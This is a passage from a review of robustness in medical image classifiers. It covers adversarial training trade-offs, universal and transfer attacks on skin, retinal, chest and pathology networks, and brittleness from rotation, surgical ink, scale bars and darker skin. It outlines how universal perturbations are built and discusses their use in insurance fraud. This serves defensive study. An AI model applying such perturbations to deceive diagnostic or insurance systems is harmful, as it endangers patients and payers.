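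Rodriguez and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered images. They attacked about 150 images from each class, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score only about 50% on their two-class tasks. On chest X-rays at an epsilon of 10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by at least 60 points, to between 61.1% and 82.1%. Accuracy on unaltered X-rays fell from about 97% to between 84.9% and 94.0%, depending on the network. On skin images at an epsilon of 1, accuracy under attack rose by more than 73 points, to between 74.5% and 82.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to between 88.0% and 89.6%.

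The loss of accuracy on skin images is probably 5 to 7 points, but the starting values are uncertain. For each of the four ordinary ResNets, the published accuracy on unaltered images is the same for skin and OCT to two decimal places, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Small networks also lost their consistent advantage after adversarial training. ResNet-8 was then the most robust ResNet on chest and skin images, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT scans and the most accurate on unaltered OCT scans.

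Finlayson and colleagues called this trade-off an ethical problem in 2018. If accuracy falls by seven points, seven more patients in every hundred get a wrong result, even if no one attacks the classifier. A hospital might accept that loss in a program that approves insurance payments, where someone has a reason to cheat, but it is much harder to justify in a screening clinic where the only likely perturbations are blur and poor lighting.

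## Attacks that use one perturbation for every image or a substitute model

Most of the attacks described so far need the full model and a new calculation for every image. An outsider is unlikely to have the model, and a dishonest clinic might prefer a pattern that it can prepare in advance and add to any image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built single patterns that work on many images, but they needed the model to build them. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, assumed that the attacker has no access to the model and must use a substitute model, and measured how much the attack weakens when the substitute differs from the target.

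### How one pattern is built from many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. The adversarial patch of 2018 also worked on many images, but it was conspicuous and covered part of the picture. The patterns that Hirano and colleagues built cover the whole image and are almost invisible. In symbols, the attacker looks for a pattern $\rho$ that solves

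$$\max_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\{C(x+\rho)\ne C(x)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\rho\|_p\le\xi$$

where $C(x)$ is the class the network gives to image $x$, $X$ is a set of images and $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern. The quantity to maximise is the fooling ratio. The search works roughly like this:

1. Start with an empty pattern.
2. Pick a training image at random and add the current pattern to it.
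3. If the network still gives its original answer, calculate a small one-step gradient attack (FGSM) on this image and add it to the pattern.
4. If the pattern is now too large, shrink it to the limit.
5. Repeat for the other training images, and go through the whole set up to 15 times.

Changes that help the attack on many images add up, while those that help on only one tend to cancel out. In a targeted attack, each step pushes the image towards a class the attacker has chosen.

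Hirano and colleagues give the magnitude of a perturbation as a percentage of the average magnitude of an image in the dataset. When they limit each pixel separately, 4% is about 9 grey levels out of 255 for skin images and 10 for chest X-rays, and 6% is about 15 for retinal scans. Ma and colleagues needed at most one grey level when they calculated a new perturbation for each image, so a reusable perturbation has to be around ten times stronger.

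### Three tasks with familiar names

The tasks differ from the similar-sounding ones that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018. The chest images come from the paediatric pneumonia set, whereas the 2018 study looked for pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14. The skin classifiers choose among the seven diagnoses of HAM10000 rather than between benign and malignant.

The retinal task differs most because it uses OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) in four classes: abnormal vessel growth under the retina, diabetic macular edema, the deposits typical of early age-related macular degeneration, and a normal retina. Hirano and colleagues call the task referable diabetic retinopathy, but only the edema class is a diabetic disease. The results therefore provide little evidence about classifiers of retinal photographs.

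Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned seven ImageNet networks for each task. Average accuracy on unaltered test data was 87.3% for skin images, 95.8% for retinal scans and 98.4% for chest X-rays.

### Success rates and their ceilings

The table gives fooling ratios on test images for patterns allowed to cause any error, with the result for a random pattern of the same size in brackets. The patterns were limited in total size. Limiting the change to each pixel instead gave similar ratios for most networks.

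| Network | Skin, size 4% | Retinal scans, size 6% | Chest, size 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 70.2% (1.0%) | 81.7% (2.4%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 72.4% (0.2%) | 49.8% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 72.8% (0.4%) | 49.3% (3.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 71.2% (1.1%) | 72.6% (7.2%) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 69.6% (1.4%) | 78.0% (2.6%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 68.8% (1.3%) | 69.8% (3.9%) |
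| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 50.3% (1.3%) | 67.6% (2.8%) |

None of the networks for retinal scans and only one of the seven for chest X-rays reached the success rates above 80% claimed in the abstract. The computed patterns caused far more errors than random ones in every case, so the size of the change alone can't explain the errors.

Fooling ratios depend partly on the mix of classes in the test set, so the table does not show that the skin classifiers are the most fragile. A universal pattern often works by pushing nearly every image into the same class. The retinal test set has four classes of equal size, so doing this to every scan would change about 75% of the answers, and most of the retinal figures are close to that. In the skin set, two thirds of the images show ordinary moles and some diagnoses make up only 1% or 2%, so pushing every image into a rare class changes nearly all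 the answers. A fooling ratio of 92% for skin and one of 72% for retinal scans can therefore reflect equally complete failures.

The same arithmetic explains the chest results for the two VGG networks. The test set is half healthy and half pneumonia, so a network that gives the same answer to every image has a fooling ratio of about 50%. Inception-v3 had a higher ratio, 81.7%, because the pattern changed most of its healthy diagnoses to pneumonia and most of its pneumonia diagnoses to healthy.

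Targeted patterns were smaller for skin and chest images, at 2%, and stayed at 6% for retinal scans. The success rate is the share of all test images that the network puts in the chosen class, including those it would have put there anyway. The random patterns show how large that share is without a computed attack.

| Chosen class | Lowest and highest success over seven networks | Random pattern |
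|---|---|---|
| Skin: ordinary mole | 89.6–97.9% | 61.0–72.1% |
| Skin: melanoma | 40.4–97.3% | 8.3–16.1% |
| Retina: normal | 32.4–84.9% | 25.0–25.9% |
| Retina: abnormal vessel growth | 88.1–98.5% | 24.2–24.9% |
| Chest: normal | 94.8–98.3% | 50.2–53.5% |
| Chest: pneumonia | 92.0–95.2% | 46.5–49.8% |

The melanoma results matter most for the fraud argument. For five of the seven networks, one fixed pattern made the network classify more than 90% of all skin images as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist would have to add the pattern to only some images, because an insurer would soon notice a clinic that diagnosed every mole as melanoma.

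The two exceptions were VGG16, at 40.4%, and VGG19, at 64.6%. Hirano and colleagues see this as a sign that shallower networks are more robust, as Rodriguez and colleagues later found for attacks on single images. But when Hirano's team tried slightly stronger patterns, of 4%, the success rate against VGG16 rose to 97.6%, so the network was not usefully robust.

### Retraining against universal patterns

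To test a defence, Hirano and colleagues computed ten perturbations against an Inception-v3 network, added them to half of the training images and trained the network for five more passes. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network and repeated the procedure five times.

On retinal scans, the fooling ratio for patterns meant to cause any error fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, though the network still misclassified about 40% of the healthy scans. On chest X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the network now called most of the attacked images normal, so it missed most cases of pneumonia where it had previously reversed most diagnoses. On skin images it fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. The class to which the network assigned most of the skin images kept changing from round to round, which suggests that the network learned to resist the patterns it had seen but remained vulnerable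 to new ones.

Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. On retinal scans and chest X-rays, their success rate fell from about 95% to that of a random pattern. On skin images it fell to about 30%, compared with about 10% for a random pattern. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training with a separate attack for each image had lowered it by several points in Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments.

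### Patterns built without medical images

Building a universal pattern this way requires the network's gradients, and the patterns generally worked poorly on other networks. Those built on Inception-v3 had an average fooling ratio of about 45% on other architectures for skin images, 10% for chest X-rays and 2% for retinal scans. Targeted patterns did no better than random ones on those architectures.

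But the attacker does not need medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used 100,000 everyday photographs to build patterns against the same medical networks. They reasoned that fine-tuning changes an ImageNet network so little that it still reacts to medical images much as it does to photographs.

Against Inception-v3, patterns of 4% magnitude had a fooling ratio of about 80% on skin images and 50% on chest X-rays. Most targeted patterns exceeded 90%. Those targeting pneumonia were an exception, at 60% to 80%, probably because the chest networks already classified about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia before any attack, which left few photographs for the search to use.

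To test whether pretraining was responsible, Minagi and colleagues also trained Inception-v3 networks from random starting weights and attacked them with patterns twice as large. The photograph-based patterns then fooled the skin network on only 50.0% of images and the chest network on 22.2%. They still fooled the retinal network on 75.3% of images, as many as patterns built from the medical training images did. Random starting weights helped against the photograph-based patterns on two of the three tasks. They did not reduce accuracy on chest X-rays, but they lowered it by about 8 points on skin images.

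A hospital that publishes its network is still exposed to attack, even if it keeps its patients' images private. If it also keeps the network private, the attacker needs a substitute model.

### What the surrogate has in common with the target

Bortsova and colleagues tested surrogates on three tasks. Two of them, detecting referable retinopathy in the Kaggle/EyePACS photographs and identifying findings in ChestX-ray14, resemble tasks in the 2018 experiment. The third replaced melanoma classification with detecting the spread of breast cancer in PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue.

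They split each task's development images into two equal halves that shared no patients. They always trained the target on the first half, and trained the surrogate on the same half, the other half or a random part of the other half. They also varied whether each network started from ImageNet weights or random ones, and whether both had the same architecture (Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121). The attacker could not send images to the target and see its outputs.

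The attacks were FGSM and PGD with an epsilon of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues chose this epsilon as the largest that still looked subtle to them, although they could already see the perturbation on chest X-rays. No radiologists or eye doctors helped judge visibility. Bortsova and colleagues note that larger perturbations did more damage but were also more visible, so medical classifiers may be harder to attack without access to the model than Ma's white-box results suggest.

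To control for random damage, they shuffled each adversarial perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of change but destroys the pattern. At this budget, the shuffled perturbations lowered AUROC by at most 0.01.

The next table shows the effect of pretraining when the target and surrogate were trained on the same images. Each figure is the target's AUROC, averaged over both attacks, both architectures and, for chest X-rays, the labels as well.

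| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random start, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

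In the retina and chest tasks, attacks transferred much better when the surrogate and target were both pretrained than when both started from random weights. When both retina networks were pretrained and had the same architecture, the target's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.00. Attacks were far less effective when only one of the two networks was pretrained. When only the target was, the retina AUROC was still 0.80 with the same architecture and 0.86 with a different one.

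Bortsova and colleagues give two possible reasons why pretraining can help attacks transfer between networks. Pretrained networks of the same architecture start with identical weights, and all pretrained networks may keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. The first reason cannot be the whole explanation, because pretraining also helped the attacker when the architectures differed. The second fits the lymph-node results, where pretraining made attacks transfer less well. Pretraining raised clean AUROC by 0.08 for the retina and 0.03 for the chest but did not raise it for lymph nodes, so the lymph-node networks may have kept little from ImageNet. This pattern is plausible, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

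In the experiments on the effect of shared data, all networks started from random weights. Each cell gives two AUROC values, the first for a surrogate with the same architecture as the target and the second for one with a different architecture.

| Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| The target's own half | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
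| The other half | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Half of the other half | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.71 |

When the substitute and target models had the same architecture, training them on different images weakened the attack in every task, most of all for lymph nodes. When the architectures differed, using different images weakened the attack on the retina model by another 0.11 but made little difference for the chest and lymph node models. Attackers with fewer images also did worse on the retina and chest tasks.

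The paper reports these results as percentages of the clean AUROC, which makes the attacks look weaker than they were. By that measure, the retina target kept 51% of its performance when its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, which is below chance.

### Whom the earlier black-box figures describe

According to Bortsova and colleagues, all earlier black-box studies of medical images had trained the surrogate on the target's own data. The 2018 surrogates also shared the target's architecture and ImageNet initialization, so the attacker lacked only the trained model itself. Results from these studies reflect the risk well for a classifier built from standard parts, such as a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the Kaggle photographs, because anyone can build a close copy, but they overstate the risk for a classifier trained on private images.

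When the surrogate and target are trained on different data, the success of an attack depends heavily on pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on a tenth of one half of the data, about 3,900 images for the retina, and attacked them using surrogates trained on all of the other half. This imitates a small company with private data facing an attacker who has a large public set. The pretrained retina target fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one, so private data alone hardly protected it. The pretrained chest target fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 and 0.62, respectively.

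For randomly initialised retina target models, AUROC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. But a screening programme could not use a classifier with an AUROC of 0.61, so its resistance to the attack has little practical value.

Bortsova and colleagues did not test a target that combines a standard pretrained architecture with a large private dataset, as systems like Gulshan's do. Both halves of their retinal set also came from the same screening network, so the surrogate's training images were more like the target's than they would be if the target were a company's model. A surrogate trained on images from another country's hospitals would probably be a worse copy. The experiment also leaves out attackers who can query the model. A dermatologist who submits photographs to an insurer, for example, sees which claims succeed, and Hirano and colleagues note that some attacks need only a model's outputs.

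Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to disclose less about the design and training data of clinical systems, and to consider unusual architectures and random starting weights if performance does not suffer much. On the retina task, however, random starting weights lowered clean AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86. Secrecy also makes research harder to reproduce. Voets and colleagues struggled to rebuild Gulshan's system partly because the original paper omitted details that an attacker would also want. Bortsova and colleagues still want developers to keep publishing how they evaluate their systems.

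### Medical foundation models

Foundation models have revived the worry about shared starting points. One team trains these large networks on a huge collection, and others use them as the base for many classifiers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, built a universal pattern against one such network, UNI2-h, and tried it on six others. They used 900 images of bowel tissue and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The search made the network's internal description of each altered image as different as possible from that of the original, rather than aiming at a wrong diagnosis.

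On new images, the pattern cut the accuracy of a nine-class tissue classifier based on UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, about chance level. The same pattern, without any adjustment, also cut accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with the network Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

These patterns transferred far better than those of Hirano and colleagues, but the conditions were easier. The perturbation limit was 20 grey levels, about eight times Bortsova's. All seven networks were vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and relate them to one another, so they resembled each other more than Inception-v3 resembles VGG16. To improve transfer, the team also randomly masked parts of the pattern and ignored some of the gradient during the search. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less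 to the others. The results are for tissue slides, and foundation models for skin, retinal or chest images may behave differently.

*When Background Matters* (2026) tests models that answer in words and reports that perturbations computed without access to one of them, the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro, still misled it on some medical images.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports average black-box transfer success of 52.8% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and 84.5% to 100% for vision transformers, on skin, retinal, chest and tissue images. These figures are much less informative than they look, because the study used ImageNet networks without training them on medical images and counted every wrong answer after the perturbation as a success. A network that has never learned to recognise melanoma or retinopathy would presumably give mostly wrong answers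 without any attack.

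## Melanoma classifiers tested with rotation, blur and pen marks

A dermoscope has no right way up, so two photographs of the same mole rarely show it at exactly the same angle. Focus, zoom and lighting also vary a little. A doctor ignores these differences, but a classifier may classify the mole as benign in one photograph and malignant in the next, even though nobody has tampered with either.

Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, trained three common convolutional networks to tell melanomas from moles in dermoscopic images. They then measured the networks' brittleness, meaning how much minor changes to an image affected the output. Both test sets contained several images of each lesion, so a change in output could not come from a difference between lesions. They made one set by altering photographs,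 for example by rotating or zooming them, and the other from repeated photographs of the same lesions, which differed naturally. All three networks were brittle on both sets.

### Diagnoses that change between photographs

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) counted how many lesions this affects. They fine-tuned 50-layer networks to tell melanomas from moles and averaged five networks to make each classifier. They trained their main classifier, Model A, on both dermoscopic and ordinary photographs, and it did about as well as dermatologists on three test sets. Well over 100 German dermatologists had assessed each of two sets, and 14 American dermatologists had assessed the third.

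The third set had 101 lesions that doctors at a veterans' medical centre in San Francisco had referred for diagnosis from photographs. Young and colleagues chose the threshold at which Model A was as sensitive as the dermatologists, a melanoma probability of 20.9%. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are images of one lesion, $p$ is the predicted probability of melanoma and $t$ is the threshold, the classifier is inconsistent on that lesion when

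$$\min_i\, p(x_i) \;\le\; t \;<\; \max_i\, p(x_i)$$

Rotating the images, mirroring them and changing their brightness or contrast made Model A's diagnoses inconsistent for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%). The share ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test sets. The model had only two classes to choose from, so at least one diagnosis of each of these lesions was wrong, sometimes the one for the original photograph.

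Most of the changes in probability were tiny, with a median of 0.014, but a change of that size can still move a lesion across the threshold, from 0.200 to 0.214. The number of inconsistent lesions therefore depends on both how much the scores move and how many lesions have scores near the threshold, so the same network would have a different rate at another threshold.

Of the 79 lesions in this set with more than one real photograph, 24 (30%) got inconsistent predictions across their photographs at the same threshold. With so few lesions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 41%, but it is probably higher than the rate for artificial changes. Some inconsistency is understandable because clinics photograph a lesion from several angles and magnifications, and a close-up shows detail that a wider view lacks.

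Young and colleagues were surprised that rotation had so much effect, because they had included rotated images in training. They suggest that an image can change in infinitely many ways, so even varied training covers only some of them.

Model A was overconfident, so a clinic could not rely on catching these errors by sending low-confidence cases to a doctor. From its results on the validation images, Young and colleagues expected 90.7% accuracy on the veterans' lesions, but it reached only 77.2%. They also tested it on 1,650 images of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrhoeic keratoses, neither of which it had seen in training. When it called these melanoma, it was as confident as it was on real melanomas. A training method that lets a network decline to answer did not help.

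### Three remedies for brittleness

Maron and colleagues tried three ways to make their networks less brittle. One was additional augmentation during training.

Test-time augmentation makes several altered copies of each new image, runs the network on all of them and averages the answers. This fully removes the effect of some changes. If the copies are the image turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, turning the original by 90 degrees produces the same four copies in a different order, so the average stays the same.

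The third, anti-aliasing, changes the network itself. A convolutional network shrinks the image in stages, often by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. For example, if a repeating row of values is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the photograph shifts by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, so the stripes disappear. Anti-aliasing takes the larger value of each overlapping pair and blurs the results slightly before dropping every second one. With a common choice of blur, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, and the largest difference between them drops from 1 to 0.25.

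All three remedies reduced brittleness to varying degrees without lowering the networks' performance. The improvement was clearer on the artificial changes than on the repeated photographs, where it was minor.

The remedies most likely help more on the artificial test than on second photographs because they use the same kinds of change as the test. Augmenting with rotations and zooms prepares the network for a test made of rotations and zooms, but a second photograph may also differ in lighting, focus, camera angle and the position of hairs. Averaging over four quarter turns doesn't help with these differences, because the four copies of the second photograph still differ from those of the first. Anti-aliasing helps mainly with small shifts. A developer who reports only the artificial test will therefore probably overestimate how much a remedy would help in a clinic.

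Young and colleagues found that test-time augmentation did not raise AUROC. This is compatible with Maron's result, because averaging can make predictions for one lesion more consistent without ranking different lesions any better.

### A public benchmark with hidden labels

Many researchers test skin classifiers on ISIC images that are much like the training images, or even duplicates of them. In September 2021, Maron, Schlager and colleagues, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, released a test set from a different, private source. It has three parts:

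- SAM (Skin Archive Munich) contains 319 unaltered dermoscopic images, of 194 melanomas and 125 moles, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.
- SAM-C contains corrupted versions of these images and tests how well a classifier copes with poor image quality.
- SAM-P contains slightly changed versions and tests how stable its predictions are.

Anyone can download the Munich benchmark's images, but the correct diagnoses are secret. Researchers send their classifier's predictions to the benchmark's creators, who score them. This prevents other teams from training on the answers or adjusting a network until it does well on this set, but it also makes every result depend on one group's willingness to keep scoring predictions.

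Outsiders could measure stability on SAM-P because, like the fooling ratio, it requires no labels. But a network that classified every lesion as a melanoma would be perfectly stable and have 60.8% accuracy on SAM.

All four networks that the benchmark's creators tested were susceptible to both the corruptions and the small changes. *Skin Cancer Segmentation and Classification Using Vision Transformer for Automatic Analysis* lists them as AlexNet, VGG16 with batch normalisation (which rescales values inside the network), ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. These range from an eight-layer design from 2012 to a 121-layer one, so the weakness affects more than one type of convolutional network.

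SAM is too small to rank networks of similar quality. If a network finds 155 of the 194 melanomas, its sensitivity is 79.9%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For a specificity of 80% on the 125 moles, the margin is 7 points.

Comparing one network's results on SAM and SAM-C is more precise, because both sets contain the same lesions and only the changed answers affect the difference. If poor image quality makes the network miss 20 melanomas it had found and find 5 it had missed, sensitivity falls by 7.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Wrongly treating the two sets as unrelated samples would widen the margin to over 8 points and make the drop look as if it could be due to chance.

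### Surgical ink and scale bars

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out, and the ink can end up in the photograph. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg measured the ink's effect on a neural network. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions before and after marking them with ink, then cropped the images to remove the ink.

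| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles cleared (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, and the share of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% to 28%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell by less than 0.05, so a study that reported only AUROC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

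With only 23 melanomas, the study can't show whether ink also helps the device detect more of them. The difference in sensitivity comes from a single lesion, and the confidence interval for the 100% estimate has a lower bound of 85.7%.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas, so the network learned to associate it with melanoma. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it correlates with the label in the dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Saliency maps linked the ink to the false alarms, but they don't show why the network reacted to it. The network might also have confused the ink with the blue-grey pigment that dermatologists look for in melanomas. Retraining it without any marked images would help distinguish the two explanations.

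Cropped images also gave better results than the photographs without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the effect of the ink. It also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and either could help the network. Comparing the first two rows of the table is a better way to measure the effect of the ink alone.

Winkler and several co-authors later tested scale bars, the small rulers that some imaging software adds to a photograph. According to the summary in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one of them the device flagged every benign lesion. Two bars also lowered AUROC significantly, from 0.953 without a bar to 0.848 and 0.520. A higher threshold could have prevented many of the false alarms caused by ink, since the classifier still ranked lesions well, but it would not help at an AUROC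 of 0.520, where the ranking is close to chance.

A clinic can avoid both problems by photographing the lesion before marking it and turning off the scale bar, as the Heidelberg researchers recommend. They found these shortcuts by testing for them, but a network may have learned others that nobody has thought to test for, and those are harder to avoid.

### Darker skin

Testing a classifier on patients with darker skin involves a distribution shift. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford between 2010 and 2020. The set covers many benign and malignant conditions besides moles and melanomas. Clinic staff took the photographs from about 15 centimetres away, usually with a smartphone and without a dermoscope.

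They grouped patients by Fitzpatrick type, a six-step scale from the palest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). For each lesion on dark skin (V or VI), they looked for one on light skin (I or II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three years. This gave 208 images of lesions on light skin (49 malignant) and 207 on dark skin (48 malignant). The remaining 241 images show skin of types III and IV.

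The tests covered three classifiers: ModelDerm, which is available online; DeepDerm, which is modelled on Esteva's system; and a network trained on HAM10000. The table gives AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions.

| Classifier | Its original test images | All of DDI | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
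| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Skin colour accounts for only part of the decline. Even on light skin, the HAM10000 network's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.72. The network was trained only on dermoscopic images of a few diagnoses, whereas DDI includes smartphone photographs, rare diseases and benign lesions that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to take a biopsy. Excluding the uncommon diseases raised the network's AUROC across all skin tones in DDI from 0.67 to 0.71, and ModelDerm's from 0.65 to 0.74.

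The gap between light and dark skin is better evidence about skin colour because Daneshjou and colleagues matched the two groups, but it is still imprecise. Each group had about 50 malignant images, so each AUROC could be off by roughly 0.09 in either direction. The gaps of 0.09 for ModelDerm and 0.11 for DeepDerm could be due to chance, and the HAM10000 network's gap of 0.15 is only just larger than chance would explain. All three gaps are in the same direction, but they come from the same images, so they are not independent confirmations.

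The gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin is harder to dismiss. At the threshold chosen on its original test data, DeepDerm detected 69% of malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin, and ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. The HAM10000 network had the highest AUROC of the three on DDI but missed most cancers on every skin type, because its original threshold was too high for the DDI images.

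Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs also had a lower sensitivity on dark skin (59%) than on light skin (72%). Daneshjou and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.00001 for this difference, which looks far too small for so few malignant images. But many datasets take their labels from dermatologists who saw only a photograph, so if the difference is real, classifiers trained on those datasets would learn from more wrong labels for patients with dark skin.

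Fine-tuning on DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin. The HAM10000 network's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.74 on light skin and from 0.57 to 0.77 on dark skin, and DeepDerm reached 0.72 and 0.74. Without the new images, training methods designed to make a classifier fairer had not reduced DeepDerm's gap. This suggests that the networks lacked examples of dark skin and that adding a few hundred can help a lot. But the training and test images came from one institution, so the gap might reappear on images from other institutions.

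*CAMEO* (2026) keeps the lesion and repaints the skin around it in different tones. Skin colour becomes a perturbation that can be tested on paired images of the same lesion, without differences between patients. For at least one lesion, an ordinary classifier's melanoma probability varied widely with the background colour. Training on repainted images gave a score of 0.810 on a test with swapped backgrounds, slightly higher than the 0.792 from training that altered the lesion instead. Performance collapsed when the repainting used one flat colour instead of a realistic skin texture, apparently because the network had learned the flat background as a new shortcut.

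Repainting cannot replace photographs of patients with dark skin, because pigment also affects how the lesion itself looks and redness is harder to photograph on dark skin. A classifier could ignore the background completely and still miss melanomas in these patients.

### Foundation models and products on sale

Newer skin classifiers often start from a foundation model, such as DermINO, trained on many kinds of skin images. *DermINO* (2025) reports that the model outperformed the best existing models on 20 datasets and claims strong robustness across skin types and sexes. This is the developers' own assessment, and the robustness claim concerns differences between patients. A model can do equally well on light and dark skin and still change its answer when someone rotates the photograph or when the photograph shows pen marks.

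Results from many studies suggest that good average performance hides large drops. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combines 18 studies and reports an AUROC of about 0.88, but finds lower accuracy on darker skin and a substantial decline in community clinics and on smartphone images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC contest had a balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult.

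Outsiders can test products on sale without access to the network, since they only need to submit images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested mobile apps this way on 102 DDI images, which its researchers call a relatively small sample. They had to exclude Aysa, a popular app, because it also takes the patient's age and symptoms as input, which DDI does not include. DDI's diagnoses are public, unlike SAM's, so a developer could already have trained on the images, as Daneshjou and colleagues did. A good score on DDI is convincing only if the developer can rule out such training.

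Public images are now also available for testing whether a product's answer changes between photographs of the same lesion. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* comes from a study of two commercial networks and has 117 series of five consecutive photographs, covering 116 lesions on 66 patients. Doctors took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two high risk scores in a row. A lesion that scored high only once could therefore go without a biopsy if no doctor was worried, even though such a study is meant to find these inconsistent cases. Experts labelled the lesions without a biopsy by consensus, using photographs from a year later where available.

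## Diabetic retinopathy classifiers tested on another country and on severer disease

A screening programme can accept a classifier's answer in the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. This is safe only if most of the classifier's errors are among the doubtful cases, but the melanoma classifier that Young and colleagues tested was often confident when it was wrong. For retinopathy, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark around this arrangement in 2019. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended it into the RETINA benchmark, which tests whether the arrangement still works on photographs from another country or of more advanced disease.

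### Two tests from two public collections

Both RETINA tests use the Kaggle/EyePACS photographs and require the network to separate referable from non-referable disease. Band and colleagues ran the first test, Country Shift, by training networks on 35,126 American photographs. They then tested the networks on 42,670 others from the same collection and on 2,929 APTOS photographs, which clinics in India took with different equipment.

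In the second, Severity Shift, they removed every severe or proliferative case from the training set, which left 33,545 photographs with at most moderate disease. They tested the networks on 40,727 photographs of those grades and on 3,524 severe or proliferative ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who has few advanced cases to train on.

The severe set contains only diseased eyes, so accuracy on it is the same as sensitivity. A program that labelled every photograph "referable" would score 100%. AUROC requires healthy images as well as diseased ones, so Band and colleagues calculated it on the severe set and the 40,727 milder photographs together.

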